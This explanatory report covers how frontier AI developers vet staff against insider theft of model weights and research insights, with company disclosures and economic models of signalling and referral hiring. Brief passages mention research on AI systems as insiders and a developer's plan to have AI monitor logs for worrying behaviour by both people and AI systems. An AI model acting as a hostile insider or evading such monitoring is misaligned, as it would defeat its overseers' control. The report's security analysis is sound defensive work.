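# How AI developers recruit and vet staff, and what it means for the security of model weights

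## What AI developers need to protect from insiders

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can build. They hold technical secrets that a foreign state or a competitor could use, and their staff need access to at least some of those secrets to do their work. How these companies recruit and vet staff therefore affects their security.

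### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the numbers inside an AI model that training sets. They determine how the model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), calls them the crown jewels of an AI company. The study drew on published literature and interviews with 32 experts. Weights are so valuable largely because training is expensive. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that cost and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND estimated that the computing power costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (a thousand tokens, or word fragments, make about 750 words), and a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

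A developer cannot call back a copied set of weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing, and the thief can make further copies for almost nothing. As long as a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. None of that reaches a copy on somebody else's machines, whose new owner can also retrain it to behave differently. A court can order deletion, but it has no good way to confirm that the last copy is gone, and a foreign intelligence service would ignore the order anyway. By 2024 RAND already counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had "irreversibly leaked"; it cited press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. (If a developer publishes a model's weights on purpose, the problem disappears,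 because there is no longer any point in guarding a particular copy.)

The size of a frontier model's weights makes them slightly harder to steal. They fill terabytes of storage, so nobody can memorise them, and sending a single terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours. A developer can keep every copy on a small number of servers and watch for large transfers.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, cannot be guarded in the same way. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to cover them. Some insights concern training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make it cheaper and faster to run. A complete training system may take tens of thousands of lines of code, while a tuning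 trick may fit into two sentences. The same insight often exists in code, internal documents, slides and the memories of a dozen researchers. Participants in the study's workshop pointed out that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

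An honest engineer who resigns leaves the weights behind, but he takes what he has learned with him and may not realise which parts of it his former employer considers secret.

The value of stolen weights and stolen insights also depends on who steals them. A thief can use weights immediately. An insight lets a thief build models, possibly over several generations, but only if the thief also has the chips, data and engineers. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. A rival that obtained the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. A well-funded state laboratory might therefore prefer a researcher who reveals methods to a copy of the weights, while a criminal gang would want the weights, because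 it could only sell an insight to someone else.

### Four kinds of insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, broadly defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors, repair staff and people who have left the organisation. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, use the word only for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Paul Martin formerly headed the British government's centre for protecting national infrastructure. The paper is mainly about AI systems as insiders, but it starts from what security practitioners have learned about human ones.

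An insider is an employee, contractor or other trusted party to whom an organisation has given access. This wider sense of the word is more useful for discussing hiring than one limited to people who have betrayed the organisation, since nobody has done so at the point of hire. Insider risk is the risk that an insider causes harm through that access, whether deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. A hostile insider misuses the access on purpose.

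The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about many things, but they broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of danger to weights. Two years later, the 20 experts in AI and security who took part in the study of algorithmic insights ranked human intelligence, meaning attacks that work by influencing people, above every other category of threat. These are informed opinions, and neither study counted incidents at AI developers, so a company cannot use them to estimate how many hostile insiders to expect.

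People become dangerous by different routes, and the route decides whether a check at hiring has anything to find.

| Kind of insider | Example | What a check at hiring could find, in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Planted before hiring | An intelligence service trains an agent in machine learning and has him apply for a research post | A false identity, an invented work history, ties to the service |
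| Recruited or coerced afterwards | A stranger pays an engineer for a trivial document, then threatens to expose her unless she copies a secret one | Debts or relationships that would make pressure easier |
| Self-motivated | An employee who missed a promotion copies files to take to a rival | Earlier dishonesty, if it left a record |
| Careless | A researcher explains an unpublished training method over dinner at a conference | Very little |

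A planted insider is the only kind who is already hostile when vetted and has prepared for the vetting. A capable intelligence service can give its agent a real degree and years of real employment, and it can use people it trained long before it chose a target. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the method costly but highly effective, and concede that such operatives remain difficult to detect.

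For the others, the check comes too early. Most people in debt never become spies, and an employee who will feel cheated of a promotion in three years has no grievance today. Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became active after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common. The most skilled insiders may never be discovered, so a count of known cases could well understate the number who were planted, by an unknown amount. But unless undiscovered plants are very numerous, most of the people who will one day misuse their access would pass an honest check at hiring.

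The four categories overlap in practice. The researcher at dinner is only careless from her own point of view, but the stranger asking her questions may be gathering information deliberately. An aggrieved employee may start alone and then look for a foreign buyer. Martin and Mercer treat intent and outside influence as matters of degree, which probably describes real cases better than a table can.

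Lawful dissent does not belong in the table. An employee is not carrying out an insider attack by criticising the company's safety record, refusing an assignment, resigning in protest or taking evidence of wrongdoing to a regulator through a legally protected channel. Official lists of insider threats include "unauthorized disclosure of information", a phrase that a company could stretch to cover its critics. Protecting dissent probably also helps security, because staff who expect punishment for raising a concern are likely to keep quiet about a colleague's odd behaviour too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their security measures, at the second-lowest of their five levels of protection.

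### Ability, trustworthiness and the ways in

AI developers use coding tests, research talks and interviews to establish whether candidates can do the job. Vetting instead examines whether candidates are who they claim to be, what their history and ties are, and what might make them vulnerable to pressure. Martin and Mercer use a trust model with four parts (good intentions, integrity, competence and consistency), and a technical interview mostly tests competence. Whoever plants a candidate will have made sure that person is good at the work, so harder technical tests will not keep the plant out and may even eliminate some of the honest candidates competing for the job.

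Checks before hiring usually start by verifying a candidate's identity documents, education and work history, and looking for a criminal record. Stricter regimes also examine debts and known associations with hostile parties, and include a psychological assessment. Continuous vetting repeats these checks, or keeps them running, after the person starts work, so that the employer learns of a new debt or an arrest. Employers can combine it with software that flags unusual behaviour on their systems and a confidential way for colleagues to report concerns. Only these later measures have a chance of working against insiders who turn after joining. Departures also need attention. When CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, it added advice on remote work and on employees who leave on bad terms, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

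The long use of these practices makes their effectiveness seem more certain than it is. Martin and Mercer, who are sympathetic to the discipline, say that many of them have only limited evidence behind them, and that practitioners still struggle to find valid and reliable signs that a person is about to become a threat.

Before any vetting happens, a candidate has to arrive from somewhere. A screening channel is a route by which candidates reach an employer and pass through some kind of filter. An AI developer has several:

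- a referral, in which a current employee recommends someone
- an open application
- an approach by a recruiter to someone who had not applied
- an internship, fellowship or residency that may lead to a permanent post
- the purchase of a company or the hiring of a whole team
- a contract with a supplier whose staff receive access

Recruitment channels differ in who screens candidates first and what that person knows about them. With an open application, the developer starts from a CV. When it buys a team, it inherits another company's hiring decisions, including any lax ones. A contractor's staff may have passed only the contractor's own checks. In a referral, one employee does the first screening by judging someone they know.

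### What stands behind vetting

Some hostile insiders will get through vetting, so developers also need measures that don't depend on identifying them. The simplest is to give fewer people access. Most staff who use a model never need to read the whole file of weights, so a developer can let them run or adjust the model through a restricted interface that does not reveal the weights. Some of the experts whom RAND consulted held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens; others thought a cut that deep unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. To protect insights, developers can use compartmentalisation, where each researcher sees only the part they need. A planted agent may then learn the secrets in one compartment, but not all of them.

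Two-person control requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. If an engineer asks to copy the weights to another server, for example, the system holds the request until a second authorised person has reviewed and approved it. A lone thief would then have to deceive a colleague or find an accomplice, and either attempt risks exposure. The rule works only if the second person examines each request rather than approving whatever a friend sends.

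These measures protect weights better than insights, because a second approver can stop a file transfer but can't stop an employee from telling someone what they know. Access limits also weaken over time as people change jobs inside the company and keep their old permissions. Martin and Mercer warn that a determined insider can usually find a way around the controls. RAND includes insiders in its threat model only from the third of its five security levels for weights, so a developer below that level is relying heavily on having hired the right people.

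Referrals are attractive because a former colleague may know things about a candidate that records don't show. Records can reveal a conviction or a false degree, but someone who worked beside her for three years may know whether she cuts corners, holds grudges or lies when work is late. The company can get that knowledge for the price of a referral bonus. However, the colleague may also be fond of her, share her blind spots, or have met her because someone arranged it. It is therefore unclear whether hiring through trusted people makes the weights safer.

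## What AI developers disclose about hiring and vetting

No frontier AI developer appears to publish what share of its staff were hired through referrals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also seem to give no figures on how often referred employees break security rules compared with other employees. Outsiders therefore cannot test whether referrals have made these developers' secrets safer.

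Companies make some statements under their own names in policies, comments to reporters and, in Anthropic's case, the filing it made to sell shares. Journalists also report accounts from current and former employees, usually without naming them. Either source may be biased, because a former employee may have a grievance and a company about to sell shares has reasons to make its security sound strong.

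### How people reach the companies

Anthropic, founded in 2021, had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi that takes the figure from the company's filing. So nobody has worked there for more than about five years, and most staff have probably worked there for much less. A Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, carried by Mint, said the leading AI companies had quickly added thousands of employees. In the same report, Aviv Nahum, who has a commercial interest in the issue because his startup sells software for detecting insider risk, reasonably asked whether the companies' ability to manage that risk was growing as fast as their workforces.

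Staff also move often between rivals. An engineer who leaves Google for OpenAI can recommend former colleagues to her new employer, but she can also take secrets with her. OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential files to their new jobs, and xAI made a similar claim in a lawsuit against an engineer who went to OpenAI. If such a claim is true, the new employer has reason to think the engineer may do the same when he leaves again.

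Only general information is public about other hiring channels. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run paid residencies or fellowships that last some months and lead to permanent jobs for some participants. These programmes let a company watch someone work before offering them a permanent job. Meta bought a large stake in the data company Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and some of his staff. None of the five developers appears to publish figures on referral bonuses, paid work trials or the checks that apply to each channel.

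### OpenAI

In June 2024 Saxena, summarising a Financial Times report for the news site Asia Financial, wrote that OpenAI and Google had stepped up vetting of staff and potential hires, amid fears that China might use them as spies. Saxena did not list the new checks, but described a system that Strider Technologies sells to employers, which flags people who need further screening. Strider collects data on how foreign agencies approach companies, including the Chinese "talent plans" that recruit scientists and engineers with high pay. One security analyst told the Financial Times that merely keeping ties to certain countries could leave a person open to exploitation. That criterion is loose for this industry, because China supplies much of the world's top AI talent and a flag for Chinese ties would pick out a great many people who will never steal anything.

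OpenAI has since hired experienced security staff. Dane Stuckey, previously at the data company Palantir, joined as chief information security officer in October 2024. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, became global head of corporate security in August 2025. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, sits on the board. Anyone can confirm these three appointments. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had also recruited from the CIA, but the newspaper cited a person familiar with each company's plans, according to *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026). It is unclear how many former CIA officers work at OpenAI, or whether any of them vets candidates.

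More is known about what OpenAI tells staff after they join. The company was already training them to recognise approaches by spies before October 2026, when prosecutors charged one of its engineers with hiding a recording device in a conference room. In one scenario, described to Mint by unnamed people familiar with the sessions, a stranger regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and works questions about the job into small talk. Trainers also warn about people who offer money, listen in cafes or start a romance. To illustrate the risk of romance, they tell a story in which a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia, then a redheaded woman, then a young man.

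The practical instructions are that staff should not wear the company's logo outside the office, should use laptop privacy screens on public transport, and should wipe whiteboards after meetings in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. This training addresses carelessness, which vetting can hardly detect. The whiteboard instruction also suggests that OpenAI doesn't fully rely on whatever checks its contractors' staff have passed. On the record, the company said only that its security team has experience in physical security, insider risk, information security and related fields.

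OpenAI also limits what employees can see. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, published in July 2025, described a system called "information tenting", under which staff may discuss a sensitive project only after they are formally admitted to it. Even senior people cannot see into one another's projects. The company had also introduced fingerprint scans and isolated, offline environments for sensitive work, including the project that produced its o1 model. Some teams complained that the arrangement slowed them down. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was investing heavily in security and was not responding to any particular breach. By November 2026, according to Constantin, the offices had turnstiles and physical "tented spaces", with private and public meeting rooms in separate areas under different access rules.

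In a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company kept most of its code in a single shared repository, and that anyone who could open it could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. The five also said that much of the research documentation had been on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and in the messaging system Slack. Some employees had raised security concerns with leaders and the board, beginning before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

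OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository holds neither the model weights nor all of the company's code. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three of the sources said it had not done before. One person said an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August 2026.

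The two accounts are compatible. OpenAI could have restricted access to its most valuable projects while leaving a large amount of useful code open to other staff. Some of the complaints also concern past practice. However, there is outside evidence that the shared repository was accessible. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and used them to get into some internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings.

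A shared code repository makes every hire a greater security risk. If an engineer hired to work on a minor product can read the code behind a dozen research projects, the company needs to trust her as much as it trusts the researchers who run them.

### Anthropic

Of the five companies, Anthropic made the most direct statement about hostile applicants, in its October 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to register its shares for sale. In a passage that Constantin quoted, the company wrote that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. It added that competitors and state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

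The statement carries more weight than a comment to a newspaper because investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing. But companies also have a reason to list every danger they can think of, so that nobody can later accuse them of hiding one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cited Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who noted that long lists of risks are common when companies go public. Unlike most items on such lists, though, the sentence about false identities reports something that has already happened.

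Anthropic's disclosure still leaves out most of what a security analyst would want to know, including the number of applicants, how Anthropic found them out and whether any of them got a job. A false identity also does not prove that an applicant wanted model weights, because some people lie about who they are to get a salary that an employer would otherwise refuse them. Anthropic knows only about the applicants whose stories broke down, which would not include an agent with a real name, a real doctorate and a concealed employer.

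Anthropic told the Financial Times that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The newspaper also reported, apparently on the word of an unnamed person familiar with the company's plans, that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching the company's own staff. In 2025 Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council, with members including the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. The council may improve the company's judgement about foreign governments, but it is unlikely to vet job candidates.

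Anthropic's most expensive disclosed measure was a delay in pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company delayed this stage for a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened protections against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. Anthropic warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

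A company that accepts those costs probably believes the threat is real. The pause also implies that Anthropic judged its existing protection inadequate for the model it was about to train. It is unclear how much of the work addressed insiders and how much addressed outside hackers. The split matters because better firewalls don't protect against an employee with legitimate access.

In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a narrower account, saying that the data included some business contact information and basic user account records. If Cathedral's version is right, the breach exposed algorithmic insights to an outsider who had not gone through Anthropic's hiring process.

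### Google, Meta and xAI

There is little public information about the other three companies. The 2024 report of tighter vetting covered Google as a whole, and it is unclear how far the changes reached Google DeepMind, its AI research arm. Like OpenAI's employees, those at Google and Anthropic have been warned about spies, according to Mint. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets, which gave the company an obvious reason for the warnings.

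Meta has put its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that is closed to other employees. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, Constantin wrote, citing the Financial Times. The restriction helps protect insights by keeping colleagues away from whiteboards and conversations. It does not protect against the people who work inside, and Meta has said little publicly about how it chose them.

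The lawsuit over the engineer who left for OpenAI is almost the only source on xAI. It concerns the engineer's departure and contains nothing about the checks the engineer passed before being hired.

### Insiders in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic has made its most detailed promises about insiders in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy is a voluntary framework that ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Until 2026 it graded safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL, a scale separate from RAND's security levels for weights. ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons.

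Anthropic's (2026) public log of changes to the policy includes its October 2024 plan for protecting such models. The company would sort employees into several clearance levels and give researchers tools that work without direct access to weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device and get approval, and the access would be temporary. The company would also plant fake weights as bait, monitor access to the real ones, and run a programme encouraging staff to report insider risks.

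Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding and said that many of the security measures were already in place. The list has no item on background checks before hiring. In context, "clearance levels" refers to which employees may see which data, though the phrase alone might imply some checks.

Anthropic then narrowed its promise about insiders. The ASL-3 security standard in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". It defines sophisticated insiders by their access rather than their skill, so the term covers anyone inside the company who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

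| Person trying to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee under a state's control, not highly sophisticated | Covered | Excluded |
| Employee under a state's control, highly sophisticated | Excluded | Excluded |

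Eight days after the change, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 protections for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4. Critics on public AI safety forums objected to the timing, since the company appeared to have weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. They also disputed Anthropic's description of the change as a "minor revision". Nobody outside the company knew what fraction of employees could request access to the relevant systems, and the policy did not specify which systems those were. Some critics doubted that a company could be well protected against organised criminals, whom the standard still covered, if it was not protected against its own staff, because criminals can bribe employees.

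Anthropic's log gives no detailed reason for the change. In general terms, the standard left some attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to their ability to cause harm. That reasoning makes sense for a government that already has a weapons programme, but less so for an employee, who can pass the weights to someone the model would help a great deal. A member of Anthropic's staff later wrote, in a public exchange about the standard, that leaving an attacker out of scope did not mean the company would be unconcerned about a theft by that attacker, and that they considered Anthropic highly protected against the groups that remained in scope.

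The size of the change depends on how many people could access those systems, which Anthropic has not published. If only a few dozen could, the company had admitted that it could not promise to stop a small group that it could watch closely. If most of its researchers could, the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal model weights. In either case, Anthropic was relying on having hired those people well and on any controls it used but had not committed to. RAND's third security level sets a stricter standard on this point because its threat model includes insiders.

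Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* pointed out that Anthropic had unilaterally committed to some of those recommendations in the earlier policy. Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on every developer, because if one stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

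Anthropic's strongest language about insiders now appears in the industry-wide recommendations of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. Anthropic states that it cannot promise to follow these recommendations on its own. They apply once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or once automation has dramatically sped up AI progress. The policy recommends that even malicious employees with the highest level of access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, so the controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. For theft of weights, it suggests protection roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi welcomed both the inclusion of the chief executive and the reference to RAND's level.

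Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI systems search them for threats, including worrying behaviour by human insiders and by the AI systems themselves. It calls this an "eyes on everything" state. The plan is part of a roadmap of public goals against which Anthropic will grade itself, but which it says are not hard commitments. It does commit to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. However, it narrowed the scope of those protections in 2025, so the commitment probably still doesn't cover the risk from employees with access to the systems that handle weights.

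### What outsiders still cannot learn

Anthropic has not said publicly what it means by strict vetting, which could be anything from checking degrees and criminal records to having investigators spend weeks interviewing a candidate's former colleagues. None of the five companies appears to disclose which jobs require deeper checks, whether it repeats them, or how often a trusted employee's recommendation lets a candidate skip a step. Withholding some of this information is reasonable, because a published list of checks would help an intelligence service prepare an agent to pass them.

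Outsiders also can't infer much from the number of known incidents, because a developer that failed to notice a theft would report the same clean record as one with excellent vetting. Security firms sometimes offer confident estimates instead. Randy Watt, whose consulting firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal after the arrest at OpenAI that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". The article gave no basis for the ratio.

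A developer could release some figures fairly safely, including the share of staff hired through each channel, the share of employees with access to model weights, and the number of applicants rejected for using a false identity. A foreign intelligence service might conclude from a high referral rate that befriending employees is worthwhile, but the playground scenario suggests that OpenAI already expects spies to think so.

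## Economic theory of hiring when candidates know more than employers

Job applicants know more about themselves than the employer does. Economists call this asymmetric information, and since the 1970s they have developed models of how each side can respond to it. Nearly all of these models concern ability, so applying their results to loyalty requires care. An employer usually learns within a year or so whether a new engineer is good at the job, but it may never learn that she copied a file for someone else.

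George Akerlof described the basic problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one will only pay what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the cars left on sale get worse. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before finding out what the worker can do.

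### How a signal works

In signalling, the better-informed side takes a costly action that reveals what it knows about itself. Spence's example has two groups of workers, one producing 1 unit of output each and the other producing 2. The employer can't tell them apart but can see how much education each person has. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. For simplicity, Spence assumes that education adds nothing to output.

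Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a required amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. Meeting it costs a less productive worker y* and a more productive worker y*/2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers will get the education. At a requirement of 1.5, for example, it would cost a less productive worker 1.5 and a more productive worker 0.75. Every hire then produces what the employer expected, so the employer keeps the rule.

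A signal can therefore separate two types of worker only if it costs the better type less, but that condition is not sufficient. If education came only in blocks of one or three units, one unit would not deter the less productive workers, and three units would cost the more productive workers 1.5, which exceeds their gain of 1.

Spence also found that a job requirement can last for years without separating productive workers from unproductive ones. If an employer assumes that people without a certain credential are unproductive, and the credential is easy enough to get, everyone gets it. The employer then never meets a good worker without one and never learns that the assumption was wrong. For the same reason, an AI developer could keep using a background questionnaire that every applicant fills in satisfactorily.

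In a footnote, Spence added that the cost of a signal may fall with one kind of capability but not with another. A doctorate in machine learning takes a gifted mathematician less effort than most people, but it isn't any easier for an honest mathematician than for a dishonest one. The degree is therefore a signal of talent but not of loyalty.

Some employers can judge talent without relying much on credentials. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2019) models firms that see a worker's education and also have direct but imperfect information about the worker, with some firms better informed than others. In the model, some able workers skip the costly education that would signal their ability, and the better-informed firms hire them at a profit. AI developers employ some of the best judges of machine-learning talent, so they can hire a brilliant 22-year-old with no degree. But such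 a candidate has a shorter record to check, and the researchers who recognise her talent have no comparable skill in recognising a spy.

### Screening by the employer

In screening, the less-informed side moves first, with a test or an offer that makes others reveal what they know. When Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics with Akerlof and Spence, NBER, an American economic research organisation, credited him with studying what poorly informed people can do to improve their position. He and Michael Rothschild had analysed a leading example, insurance, in 1976. An insurer can't see which customers are careful, but it can offer a cheaper policy that leaves the customer to pay part of any loss and a more expensive one that covers everything. Customers who expect few losses choose the cheaper policy.

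An employer can do something similar by offering a low salary with a large payment after four years. People who plan to leave soon will look elsewhere. This doesn't help much against a foreign intelligence service, because its agent may be willing to stay for four years and the service can make up the missing salary in the meantime.

A developer might instead offer a choice between a closely monitored post with access to weights and a similar post without the access or the monitoring. Honest engineers who hate monitoring would take the second. A spy would take the first, because the second offers no weights to steal. The share of spies in the sensitive post could therefore rise, although the monitoring would give the developer a better chance of catching them.

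### Montgomery's model of referral hiring

Referrals can help employers by spreading news of a job and by providing information about the candidate. Montgomery (1991), in *Social Networks and Labor-Market Outcomes*, showed how a referral can inform the employer even if the referrer offers no opinion of the candidate.

In Montgomery's model, half of workers are able and produce one unit of output, and the other half produce nothing. Each firm employs one worker and learns his ability by watching him work. To fill its next vacancy, the firm can ask him to pass an offer to someone he knows, or it can hire a stranger on the open market. People tend to know others of similar ability, so an able employee's acquaintance is more likely than a stranger to be able. Firms with able employees therefore hire through them, and the other firms use the market. Because a good candidate may receive referral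 offers from several firms, the firms bid against one another and pay referred workers more than the market wage, but they still profit from hiring by referral.

People without referrals go to the open market, which now has fewer able workers in it. The effect is easy to calculate in a simplified version of the model that Casella and Hanaki (2005) built from Montgomery's in *Information channels in labor markets*. Suppose 1,000 older workers have jobs and 1,000 younger ones don't, half of each group is able, and each younger worker knows one older worker, who is of the same type 70% of the time (an arbitrary figure). Since these links form at random, about 63% of the older workers know at least one younger worker. The 500 firms with able employees can then make about 316 referral offers, of which about 221 go to able people and 95 to others. That leaves 279 able workers and 405 unproductive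 ones on the open market, where the share of able people has dropped from 50% to 41%. An able person without a referral is paid the wage of this weaker pool.

The argument applies to loyalty only if two of its assumptions hold for loyalty too. The first is that the firm knows what its own employee is like. That is reasonable for ability, but a company that has seen three years of an engineer's work may have no evidence about whether a foreign government is paying him. If one is, and he is good at his job, the company will trust his recommendations as much as anyone's.

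The second assumption is that younger workers can't choose to link themselves only to the most desirable older ones. Casella and Hanaki identify this as one reason a personal connection carries information. The assumption is reasonable for people who meet at university or happen to share an office, but not for an intelligence officer who picks out an employee and arranges to meet her, as in the playground scenario that OpenAI uses in training. If a candidate can choose his referrer, an employer learns little about him from the fact that he knows a good employee.

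Casella and Hanaki mainly asked whether signalling could replace referrals. In their model, workers without a referral can pay for an exam that able people are more likely to pass. Suppose a certificate raises the wage by 0.5. If able workers pass 90% of the time and others 10%, any fee between 0.05 and 0.45 will attract only the able. If the pass rates are 60% and 40%, the fee has to lie between 0.20 and 0.30. A less precise exam must therefore cost more to be informative, and the more it costs, the more a firm saves by hiring an employee's acquaintance instead. Casella and Hanaki found that referral hiring survived in most of the cases they examined. Firms sometimes preferred referrals even when the person referred was less likely than average to be productive, because hiring that way was cheap. Heavy use of referrals at an AI developer would therefore not prove that referred hires are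 better.

### Saloner's old boy network

Montgomery's employee is passive and simply passes an offer to someone he knows. *Old Boy Networks as Screening Mechanisms* (Saloner, 1985) had earlier given the referrer a more active part. An old boy network is a circle of people, originally men from the same schools, who help one another into good positions. According to *Job Market Signalling Via Social Ties* (Safi, 2020), firms and employees in Saloner's model both want to hire the most able applicants. An employer who can count on this only has to consider how much the referrer knows, because the referrer has no reason to mislead.

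The assumption is plausible for ability in a small research team, where a weak colleague makes extra work for the person who recommended her. It is less plausible for loyalty, because a talented spy does his share of the work and may be pleasant to work with.

A network can also screen by keeping strangers out. *The Old-Boy Network and the Young-Gun Effect* (Taylor 2000) models a network whose members protect themselves from incompetent and opportunistic people by rarely dealing with anyone unproven. Those opportunistic people are about as close as this literature comes to the security problem. Qualified people outside the network lose opportunities as a result. The network also recruits too few new members, because whoever brings one in bears the trouble while everyone else shares the benefit. An AI developer that hired only within a trusted circle would turn away many honest researchers,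 and it would still be at risk if someone hostile had already joined the circle.

### What referrers want

Safi dropped the assumption of a shared aim. In his model, an employee has an imperfect impression of an applicant's ability and chooses how strongly to recommend the applicant. A stronger recommendation gets the applicant a higher wage and the employee more gratitude, but the employee loses some reputation if it proves inaccurate.

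In Safi's model, the employee always overstates his private rating of the applicant. The employer expects this and can partly correct for it. For example, if every referrer adds two points for friendship on a scale from 0 to 10, an employer who hears "seven" can infer that the referrer means five. But referrers who privately think eight, nine or ten will all say "ten", the top of the scale, so the employer can't tell those applicants apart. Referrals in the model therefore convey least about the strongest applicants, who do better by taking the employer's formal tests.

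In Safi's model, when reputation matters enough, a firm can learn more from recommendations by an applicant's acquaintances than from those by close friends, even though the friends know the applicant better.

Frontier developers recruit mostly from the top of the ability range, where candidates get similar recommendations. Recommendations probably differ even less on trustworthiness, because hardly anyone recommends a friend as only fairly honest. If nearly every candidate gets the highest rating, a referrer with slight doubts about one will probably give the same rating as a referrer with none.

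Referral bonuses give employees a further motive to recommend candidates. A company could pay the bonus only if the new employee performs well, but many companies pay a fixed sum. *Employee referrals as a screening device*, an article in *The RAND Journal of Economics*, suggests that a fixed sum can work because employees care about their reputation inside the firm and so recommend able people anyway. According to the article, referrals can also help the firm screen candidates when employees compete for promotion and might not want a very able rival. In both cases, the employer judges the referrer by how well the new employee performs.

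### A candidate with a state behind him

Spence's reasoning also applies to trustworthiness, except that the candidates' rewards differ. In his example, one group finds the signal harder to acquire than the other, but both gain the same increase in pay. An honest candidate and one sent by a foreign state want different things from the job, and the state may value what it seeks far more than any salary.

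Suppose an honest candidate gains B from getting the job and pays h to produce some signal of trustworthiness. A state-sponsored candidate is worth V to the state if hired, and the state pays a for the same signal. The honest candidate produces the signal only if h is less than B, and the sponsored candidate forgoes it only if a is more than V. The signal separates the two if both conditions hold.

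In an example with invented figures, the job is worth $200,000 to the honest candidate and the signal costs her $50,000, so she produces it and gains $150,000. The state-sponsored candidate has to fake part of his past, which raises the cost of the same signal to $400,000. But the state values his access at $10 million, a modest sum compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so it pays for the signal and gains $9.6 million. Because both candidates produce the signal, the employer learns nothing from it.

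The signal fails even though it costs the honest candidate far less. Making it more demanding doesn't help, as the table shows.

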